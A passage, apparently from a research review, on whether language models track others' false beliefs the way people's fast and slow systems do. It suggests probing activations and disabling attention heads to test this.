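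A more serious difference is that a model's immediate answer is still a reply to a direct question, whereas the main evidence for an efficient system in people comes from responses that nobody asks for, such as a glance towards a box or a hand that drifts towards the wrong screen. The model's answer is closer to a person's hurried spoken reply, which the two-systems account would normally attribute to the flexible system. Comparing immediate answers with reasoned ones therefore tests how much a flexible reasoner gains from time, but does not test the efficient system.

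The activations that Zhu and colleagues probed are closer to an unprompted response, because the prompts did not ask what Noor believed. Even so, activations in some attention heads differentiated her view from the facts. Researchers could test these activations for signature limits, for instance by checking whether they encode where Noor last saw an object but not her mistakes about its identity.

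Researchers can also choose which parts of a model to disable, whereas in people they have to rely on brain injuries that happen by chance. Sahin and colleagues and Steele and colleagues located the components that separate outdated information from current facts when a model answers directly, but neither group has disabled them to see whether written reasoning about beliefs also depends on them. If it does, disabling them should damage both direct and reasoned answers. If a model could still reason its way to the right answer without them, it would have a second way of tracking beliefs.
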